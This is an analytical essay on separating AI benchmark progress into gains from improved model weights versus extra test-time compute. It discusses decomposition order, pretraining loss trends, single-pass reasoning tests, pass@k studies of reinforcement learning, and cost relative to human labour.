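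Both analyses assume that 3.7 Sonnet is 3.5 Sonnet with only reasoning training added. Epoch AI thought this plausible because Anthropic had described the new model, with thinking off, as an upgraded version of the old one. If Anthropic also improved the model in other ways, both analyses overstate the effect of reasoning training, which Ord notes would only strengthen his conclusion. The assumption matters less to the question of whether the weights improved at all, because 3.7 Sonnet leads by 4 to 9 points at matched tokens either way.

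Neither split applies to every kind of task, because on some tasks there is hardly any gain to divide. Ho and Berg compared reasoning models with their conventional counterparts across Epoch AI's whole collection of benchmarks and found essentially no improvement on about 10% of them. Reasoning models had little advantage at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken.

### The order problem

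Both analyses change the model first and add the tokens afterwards. Doing it the other way round can give a completely different answer. Suppose that evaluators ran an old and a new model at a low and a high budget and got these scores (the numbers are invented, but the new model's gains match Ord's figures for MATH level 5):

| | Low budget | High budget |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 45 |
| New model | 46 | 74 |

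The headline gain is 34 points, from 40 with the old model at the low budget to 74 with the new model at the high one. If the model changes first, the score rises to 46 and then to 74, so the model is credited with 6 points and spending with 28. If the budget changes first, the score rises to 45 and then to 74, so spending is credited with 5 points and the model with 29. Depending on the order, a headline could therefore attribute 82% of the gain to spending or 85% to the model.

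Averaging the two orders gives the model 17.5 points and spending 16.5. This average, which game theorists call the Shapley value, favours neither order, but it doesn't show why they disagree. The better model alone adds 6 points and the bigger budget alone adds 5, while the other 23 appear only when both change. Averaging gives half of those 23 points to each side, though nothing in the table justifies an equal split. Reporting the three numbers separately is more informative.

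If the old model gains b₁ points per tenfold increase in tokens and the new one gains b₂, this joint part is (b₂ − b₁) times the number of tenfold steps between the budgets. When b₁ and b₂ are equal, the joint part is zero and the order doesn't matter. The order matters most when training makes b₂ much larger than b₁, as it does when a developer turns a conventional model into a reasoning model.

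Ord's method doesn't use the top right cell of the table, the old model at the high budget. Nobody seems to have measured this for 3.5 Sonnet, and a conventional model may stop writing long before it reaches such a budget. The closest evidence is GPT-4o's four-point gain from voting on the AIME. This suggests that a bigger budget alone would have added little to the old models, although voting uses tokens differently from longer thinking.

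In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared two open models at low and high reasoning effort, which gives a complete grid. OpenAI released the models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day, and the larger one took nine times as much computation to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as many points as the smaller one for the same proportional increase in tokens, so most of its gain from extra reasoning was joint. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools, the smaller model gained more, so the joint part would be negative, and counting spending first would give spending a larger share of the credit than counting it second. On the harder benchmarks, the larger model tended to gain more from the same proportional increase in tokens.

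### Who gets the credit

A single task makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose the old model fails it at any budget, while the new model fails at a low budget and succeeds at a high one. Switching models before raising the budget attributes the whole gain to spending, because the new model still fails at the low budget, while the reverse order attributes the whole gain to the model.

Ord attributes the gain to spending because someone has to pay for the tokens for every question. Reinforcement learning taught 3.7 Sonnet to use much longer chains of thought well, but a user who wants the full gain on MATH level 5 pays about 30 times as much per question. *How Well Does RL Scale?* estimates that this training raised the total training cost of the first reasoning models by only about 1%. Ord also sees extra inference as giving a model more time to solve a problem, not as making it more intelligent.

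Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, largely accepts his account of the mechanism. Reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of test-time compute, largely by making longer outputs useful. Harder tasks often need more steps, and the training doesn't seem to fit more steps into each token. But the best argument for crediting the model is that the old model couldn't have done these tasks on any budget, so it is strange to attribute the gain to spending.

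Ord's figures are a good account of what users have to pay for. "Mostly from inference-scaling" becomes misleading when people take it to mean that the old model could have had most of the gain with a bigger budget. (A separate objection, which Ryan Greenblatt makes in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, is that models also use more compute because they now complete larger tasks.)

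Training also affects how far a test-time budget can usefully grow. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes two cases. In the first, a model trained with chains of thought of up to 100,000 tokens benefits from extra tokens only up to about that length. In the second, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation, the model keeps improving at a million tokens or more. Tillman believes that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 belonged to the first group, and that developers began to master extrapolation only in the year before November 2026, perhaps only in some fields.

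To make the idea measurable, Tillman defines N as a level of compute per task that covers 99% of the compute spent in training, so that a few unusually long training tasks don't count. The "ceiling" is the multiple of N at which the score stops rising. The "slope" is the gain beyond N divided by the gain predicted from the curve up to N. If a model gained 10 points per tenfold increase in compute up to N but only 6 points from the next tenfold increase, its slope would be 0.6.

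In the first case, a developer has to train the model on longer chains of thought to make them useful, so each rise in the useful budget comes with new weights. With extrapolation, anyone with enough money can raise the score of existing weights. Whether those extra points are credited to spending still depends on whether the model or the budget is changed first, since the old model might have gained nothing from the same budget. But the split now changes with the size of the budget. If the new model keeps improving and the old one has levelled off, every increase in the high budget adds to the joint part. A claim that some percentage of a gain came from inference therefore needs to state both budgets.

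### Reach, efficiency and reliability

Looking at individual tasks avoids some of this, because a higher score can mean that the model solves new tasks, solves old ones with fewer tokens, or solves them more often. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately for successive OpenAI and Anthropic models. They called a task "unlocked" if a model solved it in at least two runs, which excludes one lucky success. "Reach" is the share of tasks a model unlocks. "Efficiency" is the median number of output tokens in the runs that solved an unlocked task, and "reliability" is the share of runs that solve it.

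For each benchmark, they estimated how these measures changed from older to newer models. The regression for reach was

u = α + β₁g + β₂π + β₃gπ + ε

where u is 1 if the model unlocked the task and 0 if not. The model's release date, g, runs from 0 for the oldest model to 1 for the newest, and π is how often the other models typically solved the task. The researchers subtracted the average from both g and π. As a result, β₁ estimates the difference between the oldest and the newest model on a task of average difficulty, while β₃ captures whether the difference is larger on easy tasks or hard ones. The other two regressions were similar, with the logarithm of tokens or the solve rate in place of u. In the table, the logarithms are converted to percentages.

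| Benchmark | Reach, in points | Output tokens per solved task | Reliability, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hacking challenges | +49 | −75% | +22 |
| TerminalBench | +25 | −33% | +15 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | −19% | +10 |
| FrontierMath | +63 | no clear change | +61 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | no clear change | +22 |
| HealthBench | +10 | −49% | no clear change |

Reach rose on all six benchmarks and reliability on five. The FrontierMath figures are the largest but also the least certain, since 63 points there is between seven and eight problems. Reach improved mostly on hard tasks. The estimated gain on a hacking challenge rises from 49 points to 72 if its solve rate is 30 points below average, and falls to 11 if its solve rate is 50 points above average, because the older models could usually solve the easier challenge too.

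Newer models could look less efficient on average even if they used fewer tokens on every task, because they unlock harder tasks, which may need more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the tasks that all the models had unlocked.

| Benchmark | Tasks that all models unlocked | Change in tokens, all unlocked tasks | Change in tokens, shared tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
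| Short hacking challenges | 27 of 71 | −75% | −60% |
| TerminalBench | 50 of 86 | −33% | −39% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 71 of 100 | −19% | −22% |
| HealthBench | 22 of 100 | −49% | −37% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 39 of 100 | no clear change | no clear change |

Only four FrontierMath problems qualified, too few for an estimate. On the two software benchmarks, the token savings were slightly larger among shared tasks, as one would expect if harder tasks had obscured some of the progress. The savings were smaller on the hacking challenges and HealthBench, but the newest models still needed far fewer tokens than the oldest. These savings are the study's clearest sign of better models, because the newer models use fewer tokens on the same tasks.

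Higher reliability also saves tokens, which the efficiency column doesn't include. If a model's solve rate on a task rises from 50% to 72%, the average number of attempts per success falls from 2 to 1.4. A user who can recognise a right answer would need about 30% fewer tokens per success, even if each attempt were as long as before.

These results seem to contradict Ord's because the two studies compare different cells of the two-by-two table. Ord compared the models at the older model's small budget, where the new model in our invented example leads by 6 points. McFadyen and colleagues gave every model the same large budget, where the new model in the example leads by 29 points. All their models had reasoning training, so the study provides little evidence about the first step from a conventional model to a reasoning one.

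### How many tokens replace training

Epoch AI's compute-equivalent gain expresses an improvement as extra training compute. Another measure is how many more tokens a model with less training would need to reach the same score. Ruiloba Portilla studied this tradeoff because some proposed rules would limit training compute, and developers might get around such a limit by using more compute at inference. Ruiloba Portilla estimated that a model trained with a tenth of the compute would need about 25 times as much test-time compute (1.4 orders of magnitude) to match the score.

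The estimate comes from published test results matched with each model's estimated training compute. Ruiloba Portilla grouped the models into bands by training compute, averaged the ten best scores at each level of token use, and drew a curve for each band. On GPQA Diamond, the curve for models trained with about 10²⁵ operations reached 70% at 111,300 tokens for the whole test, while the curve for models trained with a tenth as much compute reached it at 1.6 million.

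However, those two counts differ by a factor of 14.4, which is 1.16 tenfold steps rather than 1.4. Both figures fit an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson of one to two steps. Ord cites estimates that 1,000 times the inference matches 100 times the training, or 1.5 tenfold steps of inference for each tenfold step of training.

Token counts also need adjusting for model size. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) assume that a model's size grows roughly with the square root of its training compute, and that the computation needed per token grows with model size. Under these assumptions, a model trained with ten times the compute needs 3.2 times as much computation per token. The smaller model would then need 14.4 times as many tokens but only about 4.6 times as much computation.

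The exchange rate is based on a single score on one benchmark. It holds only over a limited range, because each group's scores eventually stopped rising, and beyond that point no number of extra tokens could replace more training. The rate also depends on what the models had already learned. Many had been trained to reason, and without that training the extra tokens might have raised scores much less, so the rate already includes the part of the gain that training and tokens produced together.

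More reinforcement learning seems to save fewer tokens than more pretraining does. Ord compared the two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1, each covering roughly a hundredfold increase in compute. The extra inference raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while the extra reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. He concluded that ten times as much reinforcement learning is worth about three times as many tokens. Reinforcement learning was still good value while the amounts used were small. In his example, the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 raises the total training cost by only about 9%, whereas using three times as many tokens triples the cost of every answer.

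Epoch AI doubted that the charts could support such a precise rule. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, and the charts had few points for estimating the slopes. Better training methods can also change the slope, and in one study of smaller models, one method's slope was more than twice another's.

### From one reasoning model to the next

Ord's decomposition covers the one-time shift to reasoning models. He considered it more important to know what happens between generations of these models, but outsiders can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning because developers change so much else at the same time. Outsiders can still compare the models using the same number of tokens.

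Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, and that o3 needed about three times as many as GPT-5 on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. If a hundredfold increase in tokens raises a score from 20% to 80%, as he found to be common, a model that needs a third as many tokens would score about 14 points higher with the same number. That is more than the 4 to 9 points of training gain he found for 3.7 Sonnet, though the benchmarks differ. If the new model also used three times as many tokens as the last, it would gain roughly another 14 points, and the total gain would be split about evenly between the better model and the extra tokens.

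In a later example from Epoch AI, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. GPT-5.2 matched that score in December with about 5 million, nearly nine times fewer, but its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold. This comparison shows a fall in spending at the same score, whereas headlines usually report a higher score.

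Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast scores rose among models sold between April 2024 and November 2025. They then added the cost of running the benchmark to the regression to see how fast scores rose at a fixed cost. The table covers models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The trends are in log-odds per year, so a trend of 1.30 raises a score from 50% to 79% in a year, and 0.68 raises it from 50% to 66%.

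| Benchmark | Trend | Trend at fixed cost | Share associated with higher cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.30 | 0.68 | 48% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.10 | 0.89 | 19% |
| Mock AIME | 2.60 | 2.20 | 15% |

On the mock AIME, Ord attributed 92% of the gain to spending, while this method attributes 15% to it. The figures differ mainly because Gundlach and colleagues hold dollars fixed, not tokens, so gains from cheaper tokens count as progress at a fixed cost. Cheap models also caught up quickly in mathematics. A model that cost $0.10 to run on the test could match the score of a $1 model from three months earlier. Ord's pair of models, by contrast, spans the introduction of long reasoning.

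The regression is also fragile. Its SWE-bench row uses only 13 data points. Controlling for cost didn't change the trend for the seven models that set a new record on GPQA Diamond, so "about half" applies to the best-value models, not the record holders. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast. But developers began using more inference compute and heavier reinforcement learning within the same few months, so their effects can't be separated by timing.

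Whether the order problem persists depends on whether newer models have steeper curves. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by half-year of release and found that the curves moved upwards without getting consistently steeper. Newer models' scores generally peaked at higher token counts, though, so they could still gain from budgets at which older models had levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues found clearly steeper curves in newer models on the hacking challenges, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but little change on Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. A single split between model and spending is meaningful where the curves are parallel, but on tests where newer models have steeper curves, the model's share will keep growing with the budget at which evaluators compare them.

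## Evidence that the model itself improved

Comparing two models at the same number of tokens can show that the newer one is better, but the size of its lead depends on the number chosen. Evaluators can avoid this problem by removing nearly all test-time compute and measuring how well a model predicts existing text, or what it answers without writing out its reasoning. They can also give the older model so many attempts that test-time compute hardly limits it.

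### Predicting the next token

In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token of a text. Pretraining loss measures how well it does this, usually on text held back from training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and only the probability of "chocolate" counts. If p_i is the probability it gave to the actual token at position i, the loss over n tokens is

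L = −(1/n) Σ ln p_i.

A token that the network gave a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the sum, and one it gave a 10% chance adds 2.30, so a lower sum means better predictions. Researchers also call L the log-perplexity, because perplexity is e^L.

Measuring loss doesn't require the network to generate text, so long chains of thought and repeated attempts can't affect the result. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, because it is measured on the raw pretrained network. A fall in loss is therefore unusually clean evidence of better weights, but it covers only pretraining, the first stage of training.

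Companies rarely publish their models' losses. OpenAI did so on 22 November 2026 with *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which its chief scientist argued that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. On code from OpenAI's own codebase, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732 (the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). If these losses are averages per token, the typical probability of the right token, e^(−L), rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4, 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 48% for the unreleased model.

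### The sevenfold acceleration

Two days later METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed the trend. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted the losses against release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, t₀:

L(t) = α − β₁t − (β₂ − β₁) max(0, t − t₀).

The best fit, which excluded the unreleased model, put the breakpoint in February 2026. Loss fell by β₁ = 0.022 per year before the breakpoint and β₂ = 0.156 per year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast.

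The ratio is sensitive to the earlier slope because that slope is so small. With the later slope fixed, an earlier slope of 0.039 would make the acceleration fourfold, and one of 0.016 would make it tenfold. METR's own range is about four to ten, according to 机器之心. A straight line also fits the early years poorly, because loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then barely moved. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes the small gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years later.

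That long flat stretch suggests a less dramatic explanation for the steep line. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the steep line comes from a backlog of ordinary improvements and from computing power that OpenAI had not yet used for pretraining. gw does not insist that this is right, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default hypothesis.

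Anthropic's figures, which Kaplan published in reply to OpenAI, give some support to gw. The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 to 0.250, or 0.020 a year. By November an unreleased model had reached 0.225, a rate of 0.043 a year, which is about twice as fast. Part of that speed-up may come from ending the series with an unreleased model. If a general change in pretraining had caused OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration, Anthropic's progress would probably have sped up by more than this.

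Several problems with the data could also distort OpenAI's curve. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for this. The newer scheme has a larger vocabulary with longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so uncorrected losses would hide some of the early progress and make the later acceleration look too large. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact, and objected that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on a test made of code.

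Losses are hard to compare between models trained on different data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 in small training runs. They compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on one fixed text would have favoured models trained on similar text. Better data reduced the training compute needed 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. If the same holds at large scale, much of the improvement in weights comes from the same changes in data that make losses hard to compare.

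In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 open models on code, web text and miscellaneous material, all newer than the models' training data. The three measures agreed closely, which offers some reassurance on the narrower worry about code. OpenAI's models could still differ, and nobody outside the company can repeat the test on them.

### Why loss does not predict a score

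GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, so better pretraining explains hardly any of o3's lead. The table uses figures from 机器之心's account of Kaplan's article. The last column is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
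| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3. That is plausible, but the table can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of extra test-time compute, because o3 also writes far more than GPT-4o before it answers. The Claude rows are relevant to the comparison that Ord and Epoch AI disagreed about. The older model in that comparison was the October 2024 version of 3.5 Sonnet, commonly called "Claude 3.6 Sonnet". Both analyses assumed that 3.7 Sonnet was much the same network with reasoning training added, and the equal losses fit that assumption.

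GPT-4.5 shows the opposite mismatch, since it predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss tends to set a minimum for its capability but no maximum. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could be arbitrarily capable.

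The gap between loss and scores arises because loss averages over every token, while success on a task may depend on only a few. Suppose a 1,000-token solution contains ten decisive tokens, and the model has an 80% chance of getting each right. It succeeds 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the time. If the chance per token rises to 95%, it succeeds 60% of the time. On a test text of the same length, containing the same ten tokens with the same probabilities, this improvement alone lowers the loss by only 10 × ln(0.95/0.8)/1000, or 0.0017, which was about a month's progress at OpenAI's pace before 2026. Better guesses of variable names and the wording of comments could lower the loss much more without affecting success on the task.

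Ivanov estimated how much progress loss leaves out. The regression predicted each open model's capability index from its base model's loss and its release date:

capability = α + βL + γ × date.

The 19 reasoning models came out between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so progress at fixed loss was 52% as fast (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). The 6.9 points include gains from better reinforcement learning and from any increase in tokens per answer. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to closed models.

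Loss improved faster, but METR found no matching rise in the capability index, according to 机器之心. The 2026 data are still good evidence that OpenAI's pretrained networks improved quickly, but nobody can convert "seven times faster" into benchmark points.

### Answers without written reasoning

A network can also answer a question without first writing out any working. Linch (2026) writes in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?* that a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token, can process a lot of information in parallel but take only a few steps in sequence, so it produces a snap answer. A test that allows only the final answer stops the model from building on intermediate results in a chain of thought.

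In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave models easy competition mathematics problems and required an immediate answer (*Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*). Claude Opus 4.5 solved half of the problems that would take a person about 3.5 minutes. Across earlier models, the human time for problems they could solve half the time had been doubling every nine months. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, so the 3.5-minute figure is less certain than the trend.

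That growth can't come from longer chains of thought, because the models wrote none. It is perhaps the most direct evidence that newer weights achieve more per token.

Two later studies indicate that the trend continued in 2026. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower pretraining loss reason better without a written chain of thought. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation. The correlation makes sense because predicting the next token and giving a snap answer both rely on what the network can compute in one pass. It is also a better guide than the capability index to what the fall in loss during 2026 means in practice, because the index mixes single-pass ability with everything that models gain from writing out their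 reasoning.

A "thinking off" setting is a much weaker control than Greenblatt's. It usually disables the separate block of reasoning before the answer, but the model can still work through the problem in the answer itself. A model that writes a 500-token solution before giving its result has run its network 500 times by then. Reinforcement learning can encourage this, which may be why 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor even with thinking off. Evaluators who want to rule out written reasoning have to restrict the visible output too, for instance by asking for a single number and rejecting anything longer.

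The amount of computation behind an answer can vary even when the answer is a single token. In an earlier experiment, Greenblatt found that repeating a problem several times in the prompt raised Opus 4.5's score on immediate answers from about 45% to 51%. The repeats added no new information, but they gave the network more positions at which to compute. Architecture can also increase the computation per token. draganover cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its internal results through the same layers more than once. If such a network goes through its layers four times, each token takes about four times as much computation as it would with a single pass. OpenAI's study also found that some changes in architecture improve reasoning without a chain of thought. A new model's better immediate answers may therefore come partly from extra test-time compute that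 doesn't show up in a token count.

Some benchmarks restrict attempts and tools instead of written reasoning. On WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI found that progress on it was steady but did not accelerate when reasoning models arrived, as it did on the other three measures examined. The faster gains elsewhere may have depended on generous test conditions. Epoch AI also suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of setting. These explanations are hard to separate because training for long runs with tools only helps in tests that allow them.

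### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, which seems to account for much of the progress since GPT-4o. One way to test what reinforcement learning adds is to give the base model, before any reinforcement learning, hundreds of attempts at each task. If it eventually solves every task the trained model can solve, reinforcement learning has made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones.

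Yue, Chen and colleagues made this argument in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They tested open Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion weights on mathematics, programming and questions about images, before and after reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the share of tasks solved by at least one of k samples. The trained models scored higher with one sample, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-weight base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at k = 128.

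For one pair of models, Yue and colleagues also recorded which of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME each could solve in 1,024 attempts. Both solved 19, neither solved seven, and only the base model solved the other four, so the trained model solved nothing that the base model couldn't. The base model also already gave the trained model's solutions a relatively high probability, measured as low perplexity. By contrast, training on solutions written by a stronger model did extend what a model could solve.

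At large values of k, a model can get AIME questions right by guessing, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. With 1,024 random guesses, the chance of hitting the right answer is 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or 64%. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare successes on an easier set of problems. For 24 of the 25 hardest questions that the base model had solved, at least one chain of thought was sound. They found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is much less likely to pass the tests.

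Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a sample as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were right, using another language model to judge the reasoning. By this stricter measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored higher than its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The result depends on how well the judge recognises bad reasoning, but it suggests that correct guesses had inflated the base models' scores on this exam.

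Another objection is that the training runs were too short. At Nvidia, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and following instructions. *ProRL* reports that the model learned to solve some tasks on which the starting model failed however many attempts it got. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak. On some mathematics benchmarks where it was already strong, longer training did not raise the score when the model was allowed many attempts, or lowered it, much as Yue and colleagues had found. The starting model had already learned from a stronger model's solutions, so the experiment did not test a raw base model.

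The way reinforcement learning works helps to reconcile these results. Training can reward a correct answer only if the model produces one. If the model has a 0.1% chance of success per attempt and the algorithm draws 16 samples, 98.4% of the time none will be correct and the model will get no reward to learn from. A short training run on hard problems will therefore mostly strengthen solutions that were already fairly common. A longer run over tasks of varied difficulty can teach the easier ones first, which raises the chance of success on harder ones until the model begins to earn rewards on those too.

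Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested part of this idea in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They first taught a model invented operations on strings of text, then used reinforcement learning on problems that required it to apply one operation to the result of another. The model learned to combine operations it had not seen combined and to handle longer chains than it had trained on. Reinforcement learning on single operations did not have this effect. So reinforcement learning can add a skill, at least in an artificial setting where the researchers know exactly what the model has seen.

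The best available comparison for large commercial models is between GPT-4o and o1, which had the same pretraining loss. In Balachandran and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o improved little on hard travelling salesman problems even with 256 attempts and a perfect checker. This is hard to reconcile with the view that o1's training only reduced the number of attempts needed, unless GPT-4o would have found the missing solutions after thousands more. However, GPT-4o had itself been fine-tuned, which may have made its answers less varied.

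### Two meanings of capability

Part of the dispute is about whether "capability" means what a model does with a fixed budget or the most it can reach with any budget. The first is the score function S(w, c, h) at one chosen value of c, and the second is the highest value of S as c varies. If reinforcement learning makes a rare solution common, the first rises but the second may not.

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. Reinforcement learning raises the chance to 60% on 70 of the tasks and lowers it to zero on the other 30. (The numbers are invented, but the pattern is the one that Yue and colleagues describe.)

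| Attempts per task | Base model, tasks solved | Trained model, tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 42 |
| 10 | 40 | 70 |
| 24 | 71 | 70 |
| 100 | 99 | 70 |

The table shows that training made the model more than eight times as likely to solve a task in one attempt, but also that the model can no longer solve 30 of the tasks it could solve before, even with many attempts.

Taken literally, the second definition has the same flaw as a safety test with an unlimited budget, because nearly every model would meet it. A language model normally gives every possible token a nonzero probability, so even a network with random weights would eventually produce any correct answer that fits within its output limit. (The zeros in the example stand for chances too small to matter in practice.) People who use the second definition therefore have to stop at some finite k, such as 128 or 1,024, which makes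 it a fixed-budget definition with a large budget.

Even then, an equal number of attempts may not mean equal computation. A reasoning model can use 50,000 tokens in one attempt, while a base model may finish in 1,000 and gain nothing from more. At equal token counts, the base model should get 50 attempts for each one by the trained model. In the example above, the base model would then lead by 92 tasks to 42. But it would reach 92 only with a checker that recognises the one good answer among many bad ones. Without a checker, one of its 50 answers picked at random would still be right only 5% of the time.

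## Allowing for longer tasks

An AI system can cost more to run simply because it is doing longer tasks. A programmer likewise charges more for a day's work than for an hour's, without being any less efficient. So the rise in compute per task since the first reasoning models does not by itself show that developers achieved their gains by using more compute on tasks of the same length.

### Cost as a fraction of human cost

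Ryan Greenblatt made this argument in February 2026, partly in answer to Ord's claim that recent gains came mostly from extra inference. His post for Redwood Research starts from the reason for worrying about inference costs at all, which is that they can rise only so far before the AI is too expensive to use. He therefore compares the AI's bill with what a person would charge for the same task. If a task takes a person T hours at an hourly wage w, and the AI's bill is C, the fraction is

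f = C / (wT).

Greenblatt's next premise is about how costs grow with task length. Human costs are proportional to length by definition, because a task that takes twice as long costs twice as much in wages. He expects AI systems to behave similarly on short tasks, using about twice as many tokens for twice the work, so f stays roughly constant. Beyond a certain length, which depends on the model, the model begins to struggle and f rises. He suggests that in fields where answers are easy to check, a model might need eight times the compute to double the length of task it can do.

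In Greenblatt's account, a better model is somewhat cheaper at every task length and stays on the straight part of the line for longer, so it can do longer tasks than its predecessor at the same fraction of human cost. These longer tasks cost more each, but he doesn't count that as inference scaling. He uses the term only for gains from raising that fraction, because those run out once the AI costs as much as a person.

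An example shows the difference. Suppose a person charges $100 an hour.

| Task | AI's cost | Person's cost | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $5 | $100 | 5% |
| 4 hours | $20 | $400 | 5% |
| 4 hours, with heavier spending | $200 | $400 | 50% |

From the first row to the second, the AI's cost quadruples but the fraction stays the same, so a developer could repeat this kind of progress indefinitely. The AI costs 40 times as much in the last row as in the first, with a factor of four coming from the longer task and a factor of ten from the higher fraction. Another tenfold rise in the fraction would bring the AI's cost to $2,000, five times what the person charges.

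Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the repeatable kind. He made an exception for advances such as those behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably depended on spending much more relative to human cost. The post contains no measurements to support this, and Greenblatt says its plots use invented data, only to illustrate what each kind of progress would look like.

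The argument also doesn't apply to benchmarks whose tasks have stayed the same size, such as ARC, whose puzzles did not get longer between o1 and o3. If a puzzle takes about four minutes, as one did for Ord's ten-year-old, a person at $100 an hour would charge $6.67 for it. o1 cost $1.31 per puzzle at its highest setting, or 20% of that. The December 2024 version of o3, at o3-pro's price, cost about four times the human price with six attempts and nearly 700 times with 1,024. By Greenblatt's standard, at least part of its gain over o1 came from spending more per puzzle. The version OpenAI eventually released costs much less, at $0.50 a puzzle, or 7.5% of the human price.

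### Ord's hourly rates

Both men measure the length of tasks with METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled contractors to do tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, t. For each AI agent it then fits a curve equivalent to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

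where β sets how quickly success falls off and h is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the agent should succeed half the time. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest some of the time. A time horizon is not the length of time an AI can work on its own, as METR (2026) has had to point out. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person.

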